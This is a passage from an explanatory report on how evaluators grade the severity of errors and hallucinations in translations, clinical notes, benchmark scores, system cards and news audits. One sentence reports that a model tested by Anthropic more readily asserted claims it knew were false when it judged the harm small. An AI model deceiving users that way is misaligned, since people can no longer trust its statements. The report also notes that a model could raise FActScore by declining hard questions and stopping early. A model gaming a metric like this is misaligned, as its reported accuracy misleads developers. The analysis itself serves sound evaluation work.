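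Major errors made up 12.1% of the errors in the German translations and 46.7% of those in the English translations from Chinese. Freitag and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of translating Chinese into English. But different groups of translators graded the two sets, so one group may have been stricter. Human translations also received about four times as many penalty points in the Chinese set as in the German one, which fits either explanation.

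Some types of error were major much more often than others. In the Chinese set, 71.5% of mistranslations were major, compared with 61.3% of omissions, 18.4% of grammatical errors and 1.4% of punctuation errors. Counting only the major errors gave almost the same ranking of systems as the full score.

Another group of professional translators used a simpler method, giving each passage a single rating from 0 to 6 without marking any errors, and their rankings of the systems mostly matched the MQM rankings. On individual passages, though, the two methods often disagreed about which was worse, with a rank correlation of only about 0.5 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Someone who only wants to know which system is best may not need severity grades, which matter more for comparing individual passages.

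### Errors that could change a patient's treatment

In medicine, graders can tie an error's severity to a particular decision. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues did this for notes of medical consultations in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025). They all worked for Tortus AI, which has its own software for writing such notes.

They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 transcripts, nearly all from a public collection of mock primary care consultations. GPT-4 wrote most of the notes, using different prompts and procedures, and clinicians wrote those in one experiment for comparison. Two doctors from a group of 50 then compared each note with its transcript. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note left it out.

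An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. A senior clinician with more than 20 years of experience settled disagreements.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors, as a share of errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |

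Hallucinations were much more likely than omissions to be major, and Asgari and colleagues conclude that they are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of a single error, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a doctor relying on them would probably have more to fear from omissions. The two counts aren't fully comparable, because one missing fact may span several sentences of a conversation and so be counted more than once.

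The 1.47% figure would also be higher if it counted whole notes instead of sentences. The 450 notes averaged about 29 sentences each, so if no note had more than one hallucinated sentence, 42% of the notes would have contained a hallucination. The true share is lower because some notes had several, but it could still be many times 1.47%.

In one experiment, Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of facts from the transcript before it wrote the note, which they hoped would make the details more precise. This experiment produced 25 major and 29 minor hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total from all 18 experiments. Without it, the share of hallucinations that were major would still be about 43%, but the overall hallucination rate would change. That overall rate combines results from good and bad procedures, so it doesn't describe any system that a clinic would use.

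Severity grades were useful for comparing prompts, because someone counting only hallucinations would have rejected the better one. A revised prompt produced slightly more hallucinations than the original, but most of them were minor, and it reduced both major and minor omissions.

Fabrications were the most common hallucinations, at 43%. Another 30% were negations, which are statements denying something clinically relevant. Asgari and colleagues considered negations the most worrying because they often appeared in the treatment plan section of the note and contradicted what was said in the consultation. A colleague who reads the note without having heard the consultation may be unable to tell whether it is accurate.

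### Possible harm and actual harm

A major error in these notes *could* affect a patient if left uncorrected. The consultations were mock ones, so no patient could be harmed, and Asgari and colleagues didn't test how many of the errors a doctor would notice before acting on them. An obvious contradiction may be less dangerous than a plausible wrong dose, even if both are major.

They graded the major errors again, using a method adapted from the safety assessment of medical devices. Two of them judged how much harm each error could do, from inconvenience to one patient up to the deaths of several. They combined this with how often such errors appeared in the notes to estimate the risk. On this second scale, "major" covers the death of one patient, so an error could be major on the first scale and minor on the second.

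This comes closer to measuring harm, but it uses the frequency of the error rather than of the injury. Estimating how often patients would be injured would also require knowing how often doctors miss the error, how often they act on it and how often that affects the patient. The grades are predictions by people who know medicine, so they are useful for deciding what to fix first.

Asgari and colleagues also report that their best prompts brought major errors below the rates in earlier research on notes written by people. But they say that the earlier research didn't assess how errors affected patient safety, so it can't provide a rate of major errors as they define them. In their own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the generated notes but fewer omissions.

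*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies in which only one analysed risks to patients. The hallucination rates in these studies ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Without severity grades and a common unit, it's hard to tell whether the system with the highest rate is more dangerous or whether its evaluators counted every harmless addition.

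*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* is more reassuring. It covers GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits. Both models hallucinated and left out relevant information, but their errors had a low potential for harm on average. That average could still include a few very dangerous errors, which matter most in an emergency department.

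*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* scores severity separately from general quality, so that a clear, well-organised summary can't make up for a dangerous mistake. The researchers counted the errors that several commercial-style note-taking systems made, gave them an "Impact Score" for severity, and had a doctor rate each summary on ten qualities, including accuracy, clarity and usefulness. Every system produced imperfect summaries, and the number of errors varied considerably between systems.

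Severity can also be part of the definition of an error. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which deals with instructions for patients leaving hospital, defines an omission as missing information that a patient needs for safe and effective care, so minor gaps don't count. The researchers described examples of errors but didn't estimate how common they were, because errors were hard to label reliably.

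### Mild, moderate and alarming

Vipula Rawte and colleagues proposed a more general scale in *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, summarise its three degrees:

- Mild: questionable, superficial details in otherwise correct information.
- Moderate: claims that are clearly false but seem plausible.
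- Alarming: fundamentally distorted or completely fabricated content.

Hagar and colleagues applied the scale to a task that a journalist might give a chatbot. They collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. They then put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites the documents it uses. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to testimony in a particular case, with page numbers. Each tool received 10, 100 or all 300 documents, but ChatGPT couldn't accept more than 100.

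One of the three researchers checked all 40 answers sentence by sentence. Twelve answers (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. The paper attributes ten answers to ChatGPT and fifteen to Gemini in one place, but reverses these numbers in another. The first version is almost certainly correct, since it fits both the limit on documents and the reported averages, which imply about 36 hallucinations in total.

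About a third of the hallucinations were mild, half were moderate, and five, or 14%, were alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT presented the possible ban as retaliation by American lawmakers for Chinese policy, which the document it cited didn't mention. Hagar and colleagues acknowledge that these shares are only a rough guide because the study had one grader and few answers.

Rawte and colleagues' scheme grades hallucinations by severity and also sorts them by type, such as wrong numbers or wrong dates. Nearly all the errors in the answers about TikTok were classed as "miscellaneous". The chatbots rarely invented facts or figures. More often they described a document's purpose or audience without evidence, for instance by claiming that an article was "written for a general audience". They also presented opinions as facts, turning a senator's view of TikTok's dangers into a plain statement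 that TikTok was dangerous.

The senator's opinion is also hard to grade. The chatbot may have reproduced it accurately and left out only who said it, and the opinion may even be true. The omission might matter little to a casual reader, but a journalist needs to know who made the claim. The three degrees don't capture this difference because they depend mainly on how false or invented the content is.

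The answers about the planets show the same problem. "Nine" is clearly false but plausible, so it would count as moderate. If an answer correctly says "eight" but cites a report that doesn't exist, the citation could count as alarming because it is completely fabricated, even though someone who only wants the number would be much better off with that answer. The remark about schoolchildren contains nothing false or invented, so it might not receive a grade.

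Müller and colleagues object that classifications of errors leave out the reader. This is a strong objection to Rawte and colleagues' degrees. It applies less to MQM 2.0 and the clinical grades, which require graders to consider an error's consequences, but graders still have to imagine the reader.

### How far graders agree

The annotators for *HIVE* agreed less on types of error than on correctness. Severity may be even harder to agree on, because grading it requires guessing an error's consequences.

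There is little direct evidence on how often experts agree about the severity of an error. Lommel and colleagues cite earlier research in which linguists disagreed about where an error begins and ends, what type it is and how severe it is, but they don't give figures for each. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors grade every note, but their main results don't include how often the two agreed on whether an error was present or how severe it was. Hagar and colleagues had only one grader, so they couldn't measure agreement.

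Two graders can agree on the severity of an error only if both have marked it, so the two kinds of agreement need to be compared with care. Suppose two graders each mark ten errors, six of which are the same, and give the same grade to four of those six. They agree on severity for two thirds of the errors both found, but for only 4 of the 14 that either found. The first figure measures whether they apply the grades in the same way. The second is closer to what a developer would want to know before relying on one grader.

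Experts can find it hard to agree even on whether an answer contains an error when the main question is what a good answer should have included. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, studied answers from mental health chatbots. In one example, a user mentions thoughts of self-harm, and the chatbot suggests talking to a friend or relative. Nothing in the reply is false, but it omits crisis lines, emergency services and professional help.

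Hussain and colleagues required three people from different backgrounds to agree on each label in their dataset, with a senior expert settling disagreements. They then measured how well individuals matched the labels, using F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

| Group | People | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General public | 15 | 0.67 |
| Patients | 17 | 0.62 |
| Care partners | 4 | 0.56 |
| Licensed mental health providers | 9 | 0.43 |
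| Mental health researchers | 9 | 0.41 |

Hussain and colleagues suggest that patients and carers did better than professionals because they have direct experience of mental health problems, but that doesn't explain why the general public did best. The groups were small. Only about 2% of the answers in one set contained a hallucination, and about 4% in the other contained an omission, so a few decisions could change someone's score considerably. The figures also leave out 178 of the original 233 participants, who scored below 0.2, some because they never saw an answer with an error. The results show that individuals often differ from the agreed labels, but are weak evidence about which group judges best.

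Freitag and colleagues compared the average number of penalty points each grader gave per translated passage. Each grader scored similar amounts of work from every system, so their averages should have been close. The averages ranged from 1.69 to 2.45 for the German translations and from 3.50 to 6.27 for the translations from Chinese. A stricter grader's average may be higher because they find more errors, grade the same errors more severely, or both.

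From the same data, Freitag and colleagues estimated that, with one grader per passage, a ranking close to their full results would need 951 graded passages per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

Lommel and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from language itself, not from careless or unqualified graders. A sentence can have several reasonable interpretations, and people bring different knowledge to it. This explanation is more persuasive for individual sentences than for the gap between Freitag and colleagues' graders, each of whom judged about 10,000 passages from the Chinese set. Over that many passages, differences of interpretation should mostly average out, so the strictest grader probably applied a different standard.

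Lommel and colleagues recommend samples of more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words, for a stable translation score. A sample that size reduces the effect of disagreements about single sentences, but it doesn't correct for a grader who is strict throughout. Freitag and colleagues therefore suggest having the same people grade the same passages from every system, so that a system doesn't look worse just because it got the strictest grader.

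## What automatic scores detect when an answer is altered

Expert grading is too slow and expensive for the amount of text that language models produce, so developers mostly rely on automatic scores, which a program computes by checking the text. How much a crucial error lowers the score depends on how the formula treats the surrounding claims.

### Split and check

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed a method that many later scores have adapted. A language model splits a passage into claims, and a checker looks up each one in a trusted source, such as Wikipedia. The score for the passage is

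f = (claims that the source supports) / (all claims in the passage)

A model's FActScore is the average share of facts in its answers that a reference source supports, excluding questions it declines. Min and colleagues split passages into individual facts rather than sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences at the time mixed supported and unsupported information.

The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim is equally important, and that the source doesn't conflict with itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the same assumptions. Min and colleagues tested the method on biographies because these contain specific, checkable facts and Wikipedia covers people fairly consistently. That supports the first and third assumptions, and the researchers cite earlier guidelines for the second.

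When people split the biographies into claims and checked them, for about $4 per biography, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but some findings still matter for interpreting the score. ChatGPT declined about 14% of the requests, which didn't count against it, and all three systems were less accurate in the later parts of a biography. A model could therefore raise its score by declining difficult questions and stopping early. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend publishing the share of declined questions and the number of claims alongside the score. They also describe an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

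To avoid the cost of human checking, FActScore introduces an automatic checker that finds relevant Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each claim is true. The best version for each system came within two points of the human score. But a total can be accurate even if many of the individual judgments are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. For InstructGPT, labelling claims at random would give a score of 50%, only 7.5 points from the human score, while one of the checkers that used Wikipedia was 14.1 points off. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller model did, but its totals were less accurate for two of the three systems because most of its mistakes were in the same direction, accepting unsupported claims. An accurate total therefore doesn't show that a checker can find a crucial error, which requires judging one particular claim correctly.

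### Ten claims, one of them vital

Suppose an answer about the planets contains ten claims. One states the number of planets and is vital, meaning the answer must get it right to answer the question. The other nine are background. We could weight all the claims equally, give the vital claim a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1, or fail any answer that gets a vital claim wrong.

| Answer | Equal weights | Vital claim weighs 5 | Fail if a vital claim is wrong |
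| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten claims right | 10/10 = 1.00 | 14/14 = 1.00 | Pass |
| One background claim wrong | 9/10 = 0.90 | 13/14 = 0.93 | Pass |
| Vital claim wrong | 9/10 = 0.90 | 9/14 = 0.64 | Fail |
| Vital claim left out | 9/9 = 1.00 | 9/9 = 1.00 | Pass |

With equal weights, a wrong count lowers the score no more than a wrong background claim does. The other two rules give these two answers different scores. But an answer that leaves out the count gets full marks under all three rules, because each one scores only the claims that are present. Detecting the omission requires a separate list of what the answer should have contained.

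Adding correct background claims also reduces the error's effect on the score, as it does with Romero's relevance-weighted mean. If an answer has 40 claims and only the count is wrong, it scores 39/40, or 0.98, with equal weights and 39/44, or 0.89, with the heavier weight. The pass-or-fail rule avoids this, but it doesn't distinguish an answer with one wrong vital claim from an answer with five.

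The weight of 5 is arbitrary, and it can determine whether an answer passes. With ten claims and a pass mark of 0.8, an answer with the wrong count fails if the count weighs more than 2.25 and passes if it weighs less.

### Altering the key fact on purpose

The question about the number of planets, with "nine" and the swap of Venus and Earth as wrong answers, comes from *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025). The paper shows that standard scores barely distinguish the two errors, then tests on a large scale whether scores change when someone alters the most important fact in an answer.

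The proposed scores, called VITAL, use an idea from research on search engines. In 2003 Ellen Voorhees introduced "nuggets", small pieces of information that a good answer to a question should contain. A nugget is "vital" if the answer needs it and "okay" if it is merely good to have. FActScore's claims come from the answer itself, but nuggets come from documents about the question, so they can show what the answer has left out.

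Wanner and colleagues had a language model label the claims in each answer as vital, okay or less important, judging only their importance to the question and not whether they were true. This gave them four scores:

- Vital precision is the share of the answer's vital claims that the sources support.
- Vital recall is the share of the question's vital nuggets that the answer contains.
- The response-level precision test flags an answer if any of its vital claims is unsupported.
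- The response-level recall test flags an answer if any vital nugget is missing from it.

VITALERRORS tests these scores with 6,733 questions from six existing collections. There are 3,000 single-answer questions, such as who wrote a particular song, and 3,733 open-ended ones, such as requests for a biography. The language model GPT-4o wrote a normal answer to each question. It then produced one version with the most important information removed and another with it falsified, changing as little else as possible. In one example, the question is which tribe Geronimo belonged to. The normal answer is Apache, the falsified version changes this to Sioux, and the other version omits the opening sentence, which names the tribe.

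The results for single-answer questions, in percent, were:

| Score | Normal answer | Key information missing | Key information falsified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Vital precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Recall of all nuggets | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Vital recall | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| Answers missing a vital nugget | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |

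Falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore by 6 points and vital precision by 24. Most of this difference probably arises because vital precision counts fewer claims, not because the checker recognises falsehoods any better. A normal answer had about 22 claims, of which about four were vital, so one false claim should lower FActScore by roughly 4.5 points and vital precision by roughly 23.

The falsehoods were also easier to detect near the beginning of an answer. When Wanner and colleagues calculated FActScore over only the first few claims, falsified answers scored around 60%, and the score rose as they included more of the text. A reader who only wants to know Geronimo's tribe may stop after the first sentence, which contains the error, but every correct sentence after it raises the score.

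Removing the key fact had almost no effect on either precision score. The share of answers with an unsupported vital claim fell from 45.0% to 42.2%, because an answer can't get a claim wrong if it omits it. Vital recall, however, fell by 25 points. Some earlier scores measure recall by counting the supported facts in an answer, up to a target number. They would also fail to detect the omission if the answer contained enough other supported facts to reach the target.

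### Normal answers that fail the test

The response-level precision test caught about 90% of the falsified answers but also flagged 45% of the normal ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers to single-answer questions had a falsified key fact, the test would flag about 90 of those and about 405 of the other 900, so fewer than one in five flagged answers would be falsified.

The 405 aren't all false alarms, since GPT-4o wrote the normal answers and some of them probably contain real mistakes. In others, a claim may be true but missing from the documents that came with the question, or the checker may have misjudged it. Measuring how much each cause contributes would require human labels for the normal answers.

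GPT-4o's generous labelling may also contribute. It labelled an average of 4.3 claims per normal answer as vital, although a single-answer question needs only one main piece of information. Some of these claims may repeat the same answer in different words, but each gives the test another chance to flag the text.

The recall test is worse at picking out individual answers. It flagged 68% of those with the key information missing, but also 54% of the normal ones. One reason may be that the alterations didn't always remove the answer. In the example given to GPT-4o, which asks whether water vapour or air is denser, the "missing" version drops the opening sentence but still ends by confirming that water vapour is less dense than the air it mixes with. If GPT-4o followed this example, some of the answers with "missing" information would still have answered the question. Falsified answers have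 the same problem. The altered passage about Geronimo calls him a leader of the Sioux and, in the same sentence, places him in a band of the Chiricahua Apache. A careful reader would notice the contradiction, so these errors may be less dangerous than a consistent falsehood.

VITALERRORS also has no answers in which only a background fact is altered, like the swap of Venus and Earth in the planets example. The results therefore show that the new scores react more strongly to falsified key facts than FActScore does, but not whether they also react to harmless errors. Someone could check this fairly easily by falsifying one unimportant claim in each answer and counting how often the response-level test flags the altered answer but not the original.

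### Who decides what is vital

In VITALERRORS, GPT-4o wrote the answers, altered them, split them into claims, decided which claims were vital and checked them. Wanner and colleagues see no reason to expect a different result from another model, but acknowledge that their method inherits the model's biases. If GPT-4o misinterprets a question, it may alter the wrong fact and then label that same fact as vital, which would make the test look successful.

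The paper's example of the labels, which asks who wrote the song "I Wanna Dance with Somebody", shows some inconsistency. GPT-4o split the normal answer into 22 claims and labelled two as vital, one naming George Merrill and the other Shannon Rubicam. The falsified answer names Diane Warren and David Foster instead, and GPT-4o labelled four of its claims as vital. One of the two extra claims is that the duo wrote the song specifically for Whitney Houston, though almost the same claim was only "okay" in the normal answer. If the checker accepts both extra claims and rejects the two wrong names, vital precision is 2/4, whereas with the original labels it would be 0/2. One advantage of the cruder response-level test is that its verdict would be the same either way.

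The same list shows how splitting affects the equal-weight score. Two of the 22 claims give 1987 as the song's release year, so getting the year wrong would lower the score by about nine points, even though nobody asked for it. Two more claims are that Whitney Houston is a singer and that Boy Meets Girl is a pop group. A model is unlikely to get these wrong, and they raise the score without telling the user who wrote the song.

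For open-ended questions, there may be no right answer about which claims are vital. Wanner and colleagues point out that a biography normally gives a person's occupation, achievements and birthplace, with no agreed order of importance. GPT-4o labelled about 11 claims as vital in each normal open-ended answer, and falsifying one fact lowered vital precision by only 7 points and FActScore by 5. The recall test flagged 87% of the normal answers and 91% of those with information missing, so it barely distinguishes between them. Documents about a person can contain far more nuggets than fit in a one-paragraph biography.

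Weighting claims by importance would avoid a strict division between vital and other claims. Wanner and colleagues tried weights that fall steadily from the most important claim to the least. For ten claims, the weights could be 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. An answer with only the top claim wrong would then score 45/55, or 0.82, and one with only the bottom claim wrong would score 54/55, or 0.98. But this assumes that each claim is strictly more important than the next, which Wanner and colleagues say is usually false. They leave open where the weights should come from, but suggest that the weights would have to reflect what users want and might vary with the topic. Earlier work on nuggets combined labels from several people, so a nugget counted for more if more of them considered it vital. This bases the weights on human judgment, though the labelers may not want the same things as the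 person who asked the question.

### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

Many question-answering benchmarks ask short factual questions with one accepted answer, and a grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted (for example, "I don't know"), without any splitting or weighting. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a version of this with "uncertain" as the third grade and calculated a net score by subtracting the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones.

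The third grade is useful because it separates models that decline to answer from models that guess. A net score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer can hide this difference. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly and declines the rest, while another answers 60 correctly and 31 incorrectly. Their net scores are 30 and 29, although the second model gives 55% more wrong answers. Anthropic reported a similar change in September 2026. When answering without looking anything up, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was slightly lower. Subtracting one point is the simplest penalty for a wrong answer, but the penalty can be larger or smaller.

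Grading of this kind finds crucial errors well but ignores almost everything else, because it checks only the claim that the question asks for. The table below compares it with two of the claim-based rules. The comparison assumes that only the number of planets is vital, that the grader checks only that number, and that the checker's source covers every fact.

| Answer | Share of claims supported | Any vital claim wrong? | Three-way grade |
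| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight; Venus second, Earth third | 1.00 | No | Correct |
| Eight; Earth second, Venus third | 0.33 | No | Correct |
| Nine; Venus second, Earth third | 0.67 | Yes | Incorrect |
| Nine billion; Venus second, Earth third | 0.67 | Yes | Incorrect |
| Eight, credited to a report that does not exist | 0.50 | No | Correct |
| Schoolchildren learned for decades that there were nine | 1.00 | No | Not attempted, or incorrect |

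None of the three measures distinguishes "nine" from "nine billion". The invented report passes both the three-way grade and the vital-claim rule, but it is penalised more heavily than a wrong count on the share of claims supported. The remark about schoolchildren gets a perfect score on the first measure. Its three-way grade depends on whether the grader treats it as an answer of "nine" or as no answer.

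A grader with only three options will probably also mark "I think it's nine, but I'm not sure" the same as a confident "nine", because the hedged answer is still an attempt.

### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses real ChatGPT conversations in which users had complained of a factual error. It measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are prone to errors, so it warns that the rates do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones.

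The share of answers with any error depends heavily on their length. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 5% of answers with five claims will contain an error, compared with 26% of answers with thirty. In FActScore, by contrast, adding correct claims improves the score by diluting the errors. OpenAI corrects for length in its health tests, where longer answers have more opportunities to earn points. HealthBench Professional, one of these tests, deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which reduced Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. The card's section on hallucinations describes no such correction.

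It doesn't grade the errors by severity either. An earlier OpenAI card did, according to the website Aigazine.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the share of incorrect claims fell by nearly half, but the share of answers with a major error fell by only about a third. The first figure alone gives a more favourable impression of the change. As with the clinical notes, the rate is much higher per answer than per claim, even though the per-answer rate counts only major errors.

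OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about medicine, law and finance, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*. Choosing high-stakes subjects takes some account of possible harm, but the count does not separate minor errors from serious ones. In an answer about a drug, a wrong approval year and a wrong dose would each count as one hallucinated claim.

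In an Anthropic test, Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert claims it knew to be false when it judged that they would do little harm. Because the model itself decided how much the falsehood mattered, a developer who tolerated minor errors would still need some independent check on those decisions.

Evaluations rarely score invented citations separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations* groups wrong citations with wrong dates. In OpenAI's rate of answers with any error, an invented report would presumably count the same as any other false statement. Separate reporting is possible, since Xu and colleagues have separate categories for invented entities and for invented claims about real ones. Counting how many statements have citations would not be a substitute, because in tests by Min and colleagues, PerplexityAI attached a citation to 36.0% of its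 supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

Even a single overall rate can be hard to interpret. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) tracks changes to OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. The first version gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A version published later that afternoon gave 2% and 9.4%, and the original figures were back by the next day. Sol's rate was about three times Astra's in the first version and nearly five times in the second. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and test run. Variation of that size is as large as Astra's whole rate, so it matters much more here than it would for a rate of 40%.

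Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, also complained that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't judge how precise a small rate is. If there were 500 items, a rate of 4.2% would mean 21 bad answers, with a margin of error of nearly two percentage points. With 10,000 items, the margin would be about 0.4 percentage points.

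Testing whether a model repeats errors that users had flagged comes closer to measuring severity, because people report only errors that bother them. But they can't report errors they don't recognise, so someone misled by the remark about schoolchildren has no reason to complain.

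## What audits of deployed assistants found

Several organisations have had journalists, fact-checkers or lawyers check assistants' answers, rather than relying on users' complaints. These audits test whole products, including their web search, rather than the model alone. Some also record whether an error could mislead someone, which shows how much a published error rate depends on what the auditors count as misleading.

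### How journalists graded answers about the news

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The BBC led the work. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

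The journalists used five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotes
- sourcing, meaning whether the sources given support the claims
- whether the answer separates opinion from fact
- editorialisation, meaning added words that imply a point of view the source doesn't express
- context, meaning whether a non-expert would get a complete answer that isn't misleading

On each criterion, an answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, "some issues" meant "minor inaccuracies that would not materially mislead the reader", and "significant issues" meant inaccuracies that "could materially mislead the reader". This distinction is close to the one between minor and crucial errors, although an error can materially mislead readers on a point they never asked about.

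The result depends heavily on whether less serious issues are counted. The journalists found a significant issue in 45% of the answers and an issue of some kind in 81%, so 36% had only issues they did not consider significant.

The effect is larger for factual accuracy alone. Leaving direct quotes aside, 17% of the answers had significant inaccuracies by the EBU's counts, 31% had only minor ones and 50% were completely accurate. The journalists weren't sure about the rest. A grader who failed every answer containing a false claim would therefore fail 48% of them, nearly three times as many as one who failed only the materially misleading answers.

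The five criteria would distinguish the faulty answers about the planets quite well. The answer "nine" would have a significant accuracy issue, while the swap of Venus and Earth would probably have a minor one. The invented report would fail on sourcing, and the remark about schoolchildren would fail on context. The headline figure of 45% loses most of this information because it counts every answer with a significant issue of any kind. It also excludes an answer with minor issues on all five criteria, whereas those issues would add up under the penalty points that translators use.

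### What the 45% is made of

Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of the answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. These figures overlap because one answer can fail on several criteria. The types of problem also differed between assistants. The table's accuracy column again leaves out direct quotes.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Accuracy | Context |
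| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |

Gemini has by far the highest share of answers with a significant issue, and excluding it would lower the overall share from 45% to about 34%. But it also has the fewest significant factual errors. A reader who only wanted the facts would have been slightly better off with Gemini than with ChatGPT, while a journalist who needed to trace a claim to its source would have been much worse off.

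The EBU counted an answer with no direct sources as having a significant sourcing issue. That makes sense for broadcasters, who want readers to be able to find the original story, but it means that some of the 45% may have been correct answers without links. An answer doesn't misrepresent a source just by failing to cite one, so the title of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), goes too far in giving 45% as the rate at which assistants misrepresent the news.

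Other sourcing and quotation problems were much worse than a missing link. When asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity produced two quotes, one attributed to the Unite union and one to the city council, that the BBC couldn't find in the cited articles or anywhere else. It also changed a real quote from Unite's general secretary, who had said that members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity quoted her as describing "drastic pay reductions" without "any compensation". This is nearly right as an account of the union's position, but the quotation is false because she didn't use those words. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with them.

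The grade could also depend on whose interests the journalist considered. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent 38 years in prison. The police had started the new investigation during his appeal. Someone who only wanted to know whether the police were looking for the real killer would get the right answer, but the BBC's journalist called the mistake "materially unfair to Merseyside Police". The definition of a significant inaccuracy mentions only the reader, not the people an answer is about.

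### Counts that change and counts that don't

One of the 30 questions asked how many countries will host the 2026 football World Cup, which is very similar to the question about the planets. Of the answers to it, 9% had a significant issue other than sourcing, the lowest rate for any question. The rate was 47% for a question about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake.

Both questions have numerical answers, but the number of host countries stayed the same while the death toll rose for weeks. An assistant that combines articles from different days can easily give an old figure as the current one. The assistants also gave outdated answers about people. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer included the date of his death.

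These are crucial errors but not fabrications, because each answer had once been true and many sources supported it. The EBU told its journalists to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant produced it.

The highest rate, 48%, was for "Is Trump starting a trade war?" This question has no single accepted answer, so a journalist had to decide which facts and opinions a fair reply should include. The 45% therefore includes questions on which careful people might disagree, along with those on which any two would agree.

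### Whether the assistants had improved

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so the EBU could compare the BBC's results from the two rounds. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, and the share with context problems fell from 22% to 13%.

The first round had 362 answers and the second had 237. If we treat them as independent samples, the fall from 51% to 37% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy problems fell by 6 points, with a margin of about 7, so that change could be due to chance. The real margins are probably wider, because four assistants answering the same difficult question tend to fail together.

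Two changes between the rounds also make the comparison harder to interpret, and they have opposite effects. The broadcasters had to agree on the shared questions well in advance, so the second round probably included fewer developing stories, which are the hardest for assistants. But the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones. The assistants probably improved, but it is hard to tell from these figures by how much.

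### Asking the same question every day

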